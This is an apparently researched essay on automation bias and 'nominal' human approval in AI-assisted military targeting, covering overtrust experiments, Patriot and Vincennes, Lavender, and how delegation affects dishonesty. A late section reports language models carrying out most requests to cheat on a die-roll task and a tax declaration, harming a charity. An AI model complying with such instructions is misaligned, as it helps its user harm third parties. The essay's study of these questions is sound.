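People deferred far more often in two simulated drone-strike experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 trials, a participant saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded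 participants that mistakes could kill children.

The robot's responses were random, though the participants did not know this. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
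| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot had contradicted ended up less accurate than if they had tossed a coin. The robot's appearance made little difference: people changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements even when a plain machine displayed its answers in a text box.

The task gave participants good reasons to doubt themselves, so changing their answers was not necessarily blind obedience. They had seen the symbol for less than a second, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Those who changed their answers had initially been less confident than those who did not. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures,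 and they call for studies with soldiers and police officers. Their reversal rates are not comparable with the cadets' 8.3%, because they counted only cases where the adviser disagreed.

Advice can influence moral judgments as well as factual ones. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the same adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answers again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their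 minds anyway, but the robot had about as much influence as the human.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest military study found evidence against ready deference to automated recommendations. *Black Box Warfare*, described in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human analysts than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information closed the gap.

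Shereshevsky concludes that the experiments showed no automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is good evidence against the idea that soldiers trust any machine more than a person. But comparing how people respond to human and machine recommendations does not show how often they catch mistakes. Personnel could approve fewer of a machine's recommendations than a human's and still approve most of the machine's wrong ones. They may also be more cautious when they know researchers are watching.

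If the added detail helps people recognise sound recommendations, closing the gap is an improvement. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Australian officer cadets also seemed hard to mislead. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2024), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed cadets short films of a person approaching or passing a friendly soldier while holding a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadets decided whether to shoot. Some films had a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear, so they blurred them for another 27 cadets, and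 again found no significant effect. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, and some said the pace was slow enough for them to make up their own minds.

People do not always lose trust this quickly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier experiments in which people agreed with an argument more when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human, even after they had seen the system err.

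Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who said they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, and operated under some human control and international oversight. But the survey measured stated attitudes, and an officer who believes in careful oversight may still approve the fortieth building on a list without looking closely.

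These results may differ because some participants could check the answer more easily than others. The Australian cadets could usually see what the person was holding, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of a briefly shown image. Horowitz and Kahn also found that people changed their answers more often in harder rounds. An officer reviewing a satellite image of a building is often in a position closer to that of Holbrook's participants, because the image does not show what is inside.

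### Vincennes and Patriot

Both trusting and doubting machines have contributed to deaths in military operations. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

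The US Navy's investigation described an error closer to misreading the system than deferring to it. Aegis had worked as designed and its data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. They also recommended making altitude information easier to see, so the crew's error was partly a design problem.

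During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft contributed to the accidents, and established practice favoured the automatic settings.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. It criticised the broad criteria behind that classification and pointed to a probable fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The crew that fired did roughly what the army had taught them, so it is hard to call their deference a personal failing.

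### Expertise and justified trust

Deferring to a machine is sometimes the better choice. Suppose software labels 95% of buildings correctly, an officer working alone labels 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The software will be right and the officer wrong for 19% of buildings, and the reverse will be true for 4%. If the officer overrules the software whenever they disagree, about five in six of those overrides will be mistakes.

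*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The useful skill is knowing which advice to follow, and teams of people and machines often seem to lack it. Lushenko cites findings that such teams do worse than either the human or the AI alone, whichever is better.

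Expertise helps people spot bad advice, but only to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Mosier and other researchers found that experience could even make pilots more likely to commit omission errors.

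Language models raise the same problem, because they can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised study in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a state-of-the-art language model was wrong. But a real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors had simply adopted a chatbot's assessments. The researchers compared clinical notes from consultations with and without the chatbot and could not reliably tell them apart. This is reassuring about routine use, but it does not show what the doctors would have done with a bad assessment.

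Military analysts now use AI too. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) says automation bias was probably involved in a false US intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo, although it is unclear how the analyst used the AI.

### How deference changes the error rate

A simple model shows how much deference can matter. A system is wrong in 10% of its recommendations. A reviewer who checks them independently misses 20% of the system's errors, but defers without checking in a share *d* of cases. A wrong recommendation gets through if the reviewer defers, or if the reviewer checks and misses the error. Wrong approvals, as a share of all recommendations, are therefore:

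0.1 × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.2)

A reviewer who always checks wrongly approves 2% of recommendations, while one who defers in 80% of cases wrongly approves 8.4%. On a list of sixty buildings, that is about one wrong approval compared with about five. The table also shows results for a system that is wrong only 5% of the time.

| Share of cases in which the reviewer defers | Wrong approvals, system wrong 10% of the time | Wrong approvals, system wrong 5% of the time |
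|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Improving a system can increase the number of wrong approvals if reviewers respond by deferring more often. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers defer in 20% of cases and miss 20% of the errors in the rest, they wrongly approve 3.6% of all recommendations. If engineers halve the system's error rate and reviewers then defer in 80% of cases, the figure rises to 4.2%.

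The formula leaves out correct recommendations that a reviewer wrongly rejects. If a reviewer who always checks also rejects 10% of the correct recommendations, that adds mistakes in 9% of all cases, for a total of 11%, compared with 10% from approving everything. A reviewer who cared equally about both kinds of mistake should therefore defer every time. In targeting, the two are rarely equally serious. A wrong approval can kill the people in a seed warehouse, while a wrong rejection leaves an arms depot standing until someone looks again, though the weapons in it may also kill people.

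The model also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to defer whether the recommendation is right or wrong. If the buildings that are hardest for the officer to judge are also hardest for the software, more errors will get through.

Checking only helps if the reviewer has independent evidence. In the original warehouse case, the officer had one satellite image, and it was consistent with the false label. A reviewer in that position might miss every such error, in which case wrong approvals would stay at 10% however often he checked. Telling him to be more careful would not lower that rate unless he also got better information.

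With the original numbers, a reviewer who defers in 80% of cases wrongly approves 8.4% of recommendations. A reviewer who always checked would still wrongly approve 2%, so those approvals required only the system's error. The other 6.4%, about three-quarters of the wrong approvals, required both the system's error and the reviewer's deference. But if careful officers in that job typically defer in half of cases, they would wrongly approve 6%, and only 2.4% would depend on this reviewer being less careful than his colleagues.

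## When is human approval of a target only nominal?

How often a reviewer defers to the system depends partly on the job. An officer who has to review sixty buildings before morning will check each one less carefully than an officer with six, whatever their training or temperament. Approval is nominal when the rules require it but the job leaves the reviewer almost no chance of catching an error, so the strikes would be nearly the same without it.

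Human approval makes a target list more accurate only if the reviewer rejects wrong nominations at a higher rate than right ones, so the number of rejections alone does not show whether approval is nominal. Suppose 10% of the nominations on a list are wrong and a reviewer rejects one in twenty at random. He stops 5% of the wrong strikes and 5% of the right ones, so 10% of the targets he approves are still wrong. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing could be careless or could have a very good list. An army could test its reviewers by planting false nominations among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent strikes on them, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

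### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong nomination, a reviewer needs several things:

- Time to open the file and follow up anything odd in it.
- Information that does not come from the system. A second photograph of the seed warehouse counts, but a longer printout of the software's reasons does not.
- The competence to interpret that information, including some knowledge of how the system tends to fail.
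- The authority to refuse, so that a "no" stops the strike or at least sends the file back.
- No penalty for refusing. An officer who expects a bad report for rejecting too many targets has authority only on paper.

If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. The officer in the original warehouse case had only one satellite image, and he could have studied it all day and still approved the strike. Some US lawmakers have tried to require independent information by law. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill from July that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The bill would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons. A twenty-second sign-off might satisfy that requirement, but the verification rule is harder to satisfy with a signature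 alone.

The usual example of a human who made a difference is Stanislav Petrov, whom Keating also discusses. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it false and did not pass it on as an attack. He had only minutes to decide, but he had reasons to doubt the report. The system was new, it showed just five missiles when he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds, and ground radar did not confirm them. His superiors still reprimanded him later over his paperwork.

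Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a correct decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes authorising his men to fire during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement. His men fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. His approval was mistaken but not nominal, because he could have refused and his men would have held their fire. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close combat, because soldiers there have to infer what people intend from their behaviour and surroundings.

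### The case against relying on a human check

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) examined 41 such policies, mostly for civilian decisions such as those in courts and welfare offices. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Policies in the last group usually require that the person be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh evidence beyond its output.

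Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm do not reliably help. Second, requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use, and lets agencies and vendors blame its errors on the front-line staff who were supposed to catch them.

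He would instead put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. An army could not publish everything about a targeting system, but it could still be required to show a legislature's defence committee, in private, how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

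*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into the trap when they add a person to do something that people do well and an algorithm does badly, and expect to get the strengths of both. But a person working with a machine is a new system with its own problems, and the person may lose the skill they were included for. For example, an analyst who is good at building a case from raw intelligence may be bad at spotting flaws in a finished case.

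Crootof and colleagues also point out that humans in the loop can have many roles besides correcting errors. A person may be there to take over in an emergency, slow a process down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or be accountable for it. An approval that catches no errors can therefore still serve a purpose. For example, a colonel's signature gives a court somebody to question. The problem arises when the colonel's superiors treat the signature as evidence that somebody checked the target.

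A person's place in the process also limits their influence on the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In the weakest, a person monitors a process without affecting its result. In the second, the machine does all its work and then asks a person one question, and the answer becomes the result. In the third, the person and the machine exchange questions and answers throughout. Most target approval resembles the second arrangement. The officer can approve or reject the warehouse as a target, but he cannot ask which other buildings the software considered, or what it would have concluded without the night-time lorries. The paper warns that many failures of such arrangements are outside the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

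De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), studied an American child-welfare hotline whose risk-scoring tool showed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. The call workers did not know about the fault, but they followed the tool less often when its score was wrong. This is good evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms at all. However, the workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, and a target reviewer often lacks such independent information.

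Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, doubts that the law should require a human in the loop, given significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields, including national security. A human reviewer does make decisions worse if he introduces more errors than he catches. Lobel's argument is strongest where someone can measure the system's accuracy, as a bank can when it learns which loans went unpaid. This is harder in war, because an army may never find out who was in a house it bombed.

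### The Lavender investigation

The best-known allegation of nominal approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. On 3 April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine (2024) published *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identified only by initials. It reports that all six had served in the war and had direct experience of using AI to generate targets.

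By their account, Lavender was a system for finding members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers trained it on data about known members, and it then used information from mass surveillance to look for similar features among the rest of Gaza's 2.3 million people. Abraham compares it with a "target machine" that an Israeli intelligence commander described in a 2021 book under a pen name. The commander's examples of telling features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

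Scores become a target list only when someone chooses a threshold. One officer said that Lavender listed 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Under a broad definition, the system started listing police officers and civil defence workers. He said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that superiors kept demanding more targets.

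About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections. They found that it had identified people's affiliation correctly in about 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Those wrongly identified included relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The army therefore knew roughly what share of the selections would be wrong, but not which ones.

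Reviewers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was whether the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This would catch a woman Lavender had listed by mistake, but not a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name.

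The army also set limits on how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two sources said that in the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked, and that it had on several occasions authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes another system, Where's Daddy?, which tracked people on the list and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. A wrong name on the list could therefore lead to the death of a whole household. Sources also said the alert could be hours old by the time of the strike, so the bomb sometimes killed a family while the target was elsewhere.

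The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied this account and said they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They said the system the journalists described is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Under IDF directives, analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own rules. The IDF said they assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. They also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

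The IDF described its rules, while the six officers described what they said people did in practice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) calls the two accounts partly consistent, since both describe software that gathers data and a person who acts afterwards. Whether human approval was only nominal depends on whether analysts did any real vetting between the software's initial screening and the strike. A directive can require an independent examination even as the officers working under it spend 20 seconds on each name.

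The 20 seconds, the 90% accuracy, the check for men and the civilian limits for Lavender targets all rest on anonymous sources. Fortune (2024) repeated the main figures but had not verified them. +972 shared its material with the Guardian before publication, so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation either. Some parts of the account have other support. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by an Israeli officer who headed the data science and AI centre of the signals intelligence unit 8200. The officer described a tool that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said that people made the final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement that it uses no AI system that identifies operatives.

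The most important later evidence concerns the limits on civilian deaths. In December 2024 the New York Times, after reviewing military records and interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. It also reported that the military used up much of its vetted target list within days, then turned to an unproven AI-assisted method of finding new targets. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the 7 October Hamas attack, but said its forces had followed the law. The review times and the error rate do not seem to have been publicly audited, and both could be wrong.

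### What 20 seconds can buy

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much review time could matter. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each file catch 5 of the errors, and reviewers who spend 30 minutes catch 80. Both groups approve every correct nomination.

| | 20 seconds per file | 30 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
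| Total review time | 5.6 person-hours | 500 person-hours |
| Wrong nominations caught | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 95 | 20 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 9.5% | 2.2% |

The slower review takes about 494 more hours of staff time and prevents 75 more wrong approvals, or about six and a half hours for each one prevented. An army that would not spend that time to avoid bombing the wrong house places very little value on the people inside.

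The catch rates are the weakest part of this example, because nobody has published real ones for targeting. More time helps only if reviewers can use it. Checking that a target is male takes a few seconds. If that were the only check, and one in twenty of the wrongly listed people were women, reviewers would catch 5% of the errors however long they spent.

Several layers of review can catch more errors than one. If three reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, 12.5% will get past all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if all three read the same summary from the same software, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the third review may add almost nothing.

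Time per file depends on staffing and on the length of the list:

time per file = (reviewers × hours worked) ÷ nominations

Suppose five reviewers work ten hours each and have no say over staffing, hours or the number of targets nominated. Their combined 50 hours allow 30 minutes per nomination if there are 100, three minutes if there are 1,000, and 20 seconds if there are 9,000.

The threshold affects both the length of the list and its accuracy. Suppose the commander lowers the threshold, so that the list grows from 1,000 names to 2,000, and 30% of the new names are wrong. Errors rise from 100 to 400, and the five reviewers now have 90 seconds per file to catch them, half as long as before.

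An intelligence source quoted in The Conversation called human review of every target "not feasible at all". Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names Lavender reportedly listed at its peak would take 18,500 hours, which fifty analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. So careful review was infeasible only at the speed the army chose, perhaps for good reasons, or with the staff it was willing to assign.

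Software can also save time that armies could spend on checking. Craig Jones, a geographer who studies military lawyers, says in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that AI reduces "tens of thousands of hours" of human work to seconds and minutes. If a system saves an analyst nine hours of searching, the commander can give some of those hours to review or ask for ten times as many targets. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes proponents who raise the first possibility, arguing that AI could reduce the mental burden on commanders. The second seems more likely when there is pressure for more targets.

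### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, witnesses raised the same problem at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House that examines human rights but does not write legislation. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), mentions concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions".

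*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions. A Russian summary of the story, *Конгрессу США рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (Lenta.ru, 2026), explains that as AI takes on more of the work of identifying targets, people have less time to intervene, and it becomes hard to tell whether an operator really judged the target before the strike. Time, information and authority are three of the conditions for effective review, and the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough of them to make a meaningful choice.

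The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The Commission listed nobody from the Defense Department, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics think than of how American officers work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for talks at the United Nations, had already called for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting.

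The Pentagon's standing answer is Hegseth's statement to senators that AI does not make lethal decisions. This does not answer the objection, because the witnesses accepted that a person approves each strike but questioned how much that approval was worth. A better answer would include figures on how long reviews take, how often reviewers reject targets and how often they catch planted errors. The department may not have such figures for past strikes. Asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*. If the department did not record which targets software nominated, it cannot work out how often reviewers caught the software's errors.

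### When a machine error is a human policy

Suppose a commander knows that 10% of a system's nominations are wrong, and sets a quota that leaves reviewers 20 seconds to check each one. With the invented figures above, he can expect about 95 wrong approvals in every 1,000 nominations. Like the commander who approved all sixty nominations knowing that one in twenty was wrong, he expects mistaken strikes without seeking them.

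When a commander sets a quota and accepts a known error rate, recklessness seems to be the finer legal category that best fits the killing of the wrong people. The usual categories don't fit well. The harm isn't misuse, because the commander doesn't want the wrong people killed, and it isn't a mistake, because he foresaw the rate of errors. A faulty shortcut in the system might count as misalignment, but the commander accepted the error rate. The harm is closer to structural harm, except that one person set the quota.

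The file on any one of the 95 strikes will show a wrong label and a reviewer who missed it, so an investigator will probably report a machine error, a human error or both. To identify the policy behind the strike, the investigator also needs the quota, the threshold, the staffing and the results of the accuracy check, but the file won't include them.

The counterfactual test is misleading if "operator" means only the person who signs. A more careful reviewer who also had 20 seconds would have changed little, but a commander who allowed 30 minutes per file would have prevented about 75 of the 95 wrong approvals. The test therefore has to count whoever set the pace as an operator too.

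Sometimes an enemy attack limits how long people have to review a target. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile, and their commander cannot give them more time. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, warns that time pressure can turn supervision into rubber-stamping, but accepts that there is a serious case for autonomy in military systems. If a system has to act within seconds, its users could treat it as autonomous and test it to that standard, instead of relying on human approval.

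If the six officers are right, the army waited for the men on Lavender's list to go home and bombed them there, often at night. Longer reviews might have let some of these men fight again, which is a real drawback. But reviewers did not have to decide in 20 seconds, as they might with an incoming missile, and the people who chose that pace already had an estimate of how often the names would be wrong.

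## Does handing a task to a machine change what people are willing to order?

In the warehouse cases, the commander already knew what he wanted, and the software affected only the result. Delegation might also change what people want, or at least what they are willing to ask for. If so, investigators could not treat the commander's intention as independent of the machine. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) warn that people can use machines to "disguise, whitewash, or carry out" questionable behaviour. The experiments that test this mostly involve small sums of money and mildly painful electric shocks.

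### Ten rolls of a die

The most direct evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). In the first study, 597 Americans watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

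Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a simple program do the reporting, and the researchers randomly assigned them one of three ways to instruct it.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the program which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Trained the program on one of three sets of reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
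| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people did the same task, but those with a program could choose whether to use it. The honesty rates among those who delegated were very similar to those in the first study. Köbis and colleagues had expected the example data and the dial to attract more people than the explicit rules, but about half delegated in each case. Many people took advantage of a vague way of giving instructions once they had it, but they did not seem to seek it out.

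The 15% figure does not mean that 85% of people with the dial set out to lie. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked a setting at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Someone who moved the dial one step away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, so people with the dial did cheat more.

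### Getting a result without asking for it

A participant who cheats by explicit rules must tell the program to report a one as a six, which is almost as blunt as telling the lie in person. With the dial, a participant can favour profit without mentioning a lie. The program works out which rolls to inflate, and the participant can say, or believe, that he only asked for a good result. Köbis and colleagues think this lessens the discomfort cheaters feel at seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way by others.

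Honesty also fell from 95% to about 75% under explicit rules, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps people find it a little easier to lie when a machine files the report.

Companies have already had bad results from giving software broad goals. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing software designed to maximise profit, which urged drivers to move to create artificial shortages that raised fares, and a rent-setting algorithm marketed as pursuing "every possible opportunity to increase price", which engaged in unlawful price fixing.

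A commander who wants to starve a town could use any of the three methods. With explicit rules, he would have to tell the targeting system to list grain stores, and anyone who read the order would understand it. He could train the system on an earlier campaign in which the army bombed many warehouses. Or he could ask for the targets that would most weaken the town's resistance, and let the system rank the grain stores first. The last order does not mention food, and a commander who didn't want to starve anyone might give it in the same words.

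A commander could also get what he wants by choosing the right system. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants the past reports of several agents and let them pick one. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An army that buys whichever system nominated the most targets in trials might be choosing the one that accepts the weakest evidence, even if nobody asked for that.

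### Human and machine subordinates

Commanders gave vague orders to human subordinates long before they had software. Whether machines make this worse depends on how people treat human subordinates and machines, and how each responds.

In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task to both a human agent and a language model. By the participants' own account, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as under explicit rules. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a fourth study, participants earned money and had to declare it for tax, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents 85.0%, a small but real difference.

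The agents' behaviour differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old now, so the rates may be quite different for current systems. In the die-roll task, most of these models usually still cheated after a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best.

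A soldier has a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order, and some soldiers do refuse. If a machine doesn't refuse, a commander's bad order is more likely to be carried out, even if he was no more willing to give it. He might also become more willing, because he no longer has to face an officer who asks why a grain store is on the target list. The die-roll study gives little support for that second effect, since people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans.

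Other experiments with money have had mixed results. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to share with someone else gave significantly less. Generous people were more likely than selfish ones to involve the AI, perhaps because they would have felt worse about keeping the money openly. But participants chose whether to involve it, so some may have already decided to give less.

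*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found the opposite effect. Groups cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where they had to raise enough money together to avoid a shared loss. But selfish players in that game also risked their own money, while a commander who orders a strike on someone else's town usually bears little of the harm.

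### Measuring the sense of agency

One explanation for these results is that people feel less like the cause of a harm when someone or something else carries it out. Psychologists call the feeling of causing an action and its consequences the sense of agency. People asked about it directly may give the answer that makes them look good, so researchers also use an indirect measure called intentional binding.

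A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to the brain moved their finger. Researchers therefore take shorter estimates as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

The measure can show that agency is stronger in one condition than in another, but not whether a person wanted the outcome or is responsible for it. It also seems to stop working when the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action, so nobody could use it to study a real strike order that takes an hour to carry out.

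Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used the measure on groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The victim received real, painful shocks, and whoever chose a shock earned five cents for it. In the first experiment, agents estimated the delay at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477) or only watched (475). By this measure, commanders had no greater sense of agency when they gave orders than when they watched someone else decide.

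Yet the commanders rated their responsibility at about 82%. They may have reported what they knew they should feel, or the two measures may capture different things. The effect on behaviour was also inconsistent. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.3 against 36.3). The victims in the second experiment could not tell who had made the decision, and the researchers suspect that this let agents hide behind the commander.

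In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), 48 participants could order shocks through another person or through a simple robot that pressed the button. On average, they ordered 22.5 shocks out of 60 through the person and 22.6 through the robot. They felt more responsible with the robot (86%) than with the person (76%), the opposite of what one would expect if machines made it easier to shift the blame.

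This result can be reconciled with the die-roll study. The robot had no discretion, so participants had to order every shock explicitly, and no other person shared the responsibility. In both studies, replacing a human subordinate with a machine changed people's requests very little when they had to phrase them similarly. Requests changed much more when people could leave the method to the program.

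### Cadets at the controls

Soldiers might respond differently, since their work involves giving and following orders. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared Belgian officer cadets and privates with civilian students. Civilians showed a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders. Junior cadets and privates showed no such difference, and the junior cadets' sense of agency was weaker than the civilians' even when choosing freely. Senior cadets did show the difference, possibly because of their officer training, but the researchers compared separate groups rather than following the same people over time.

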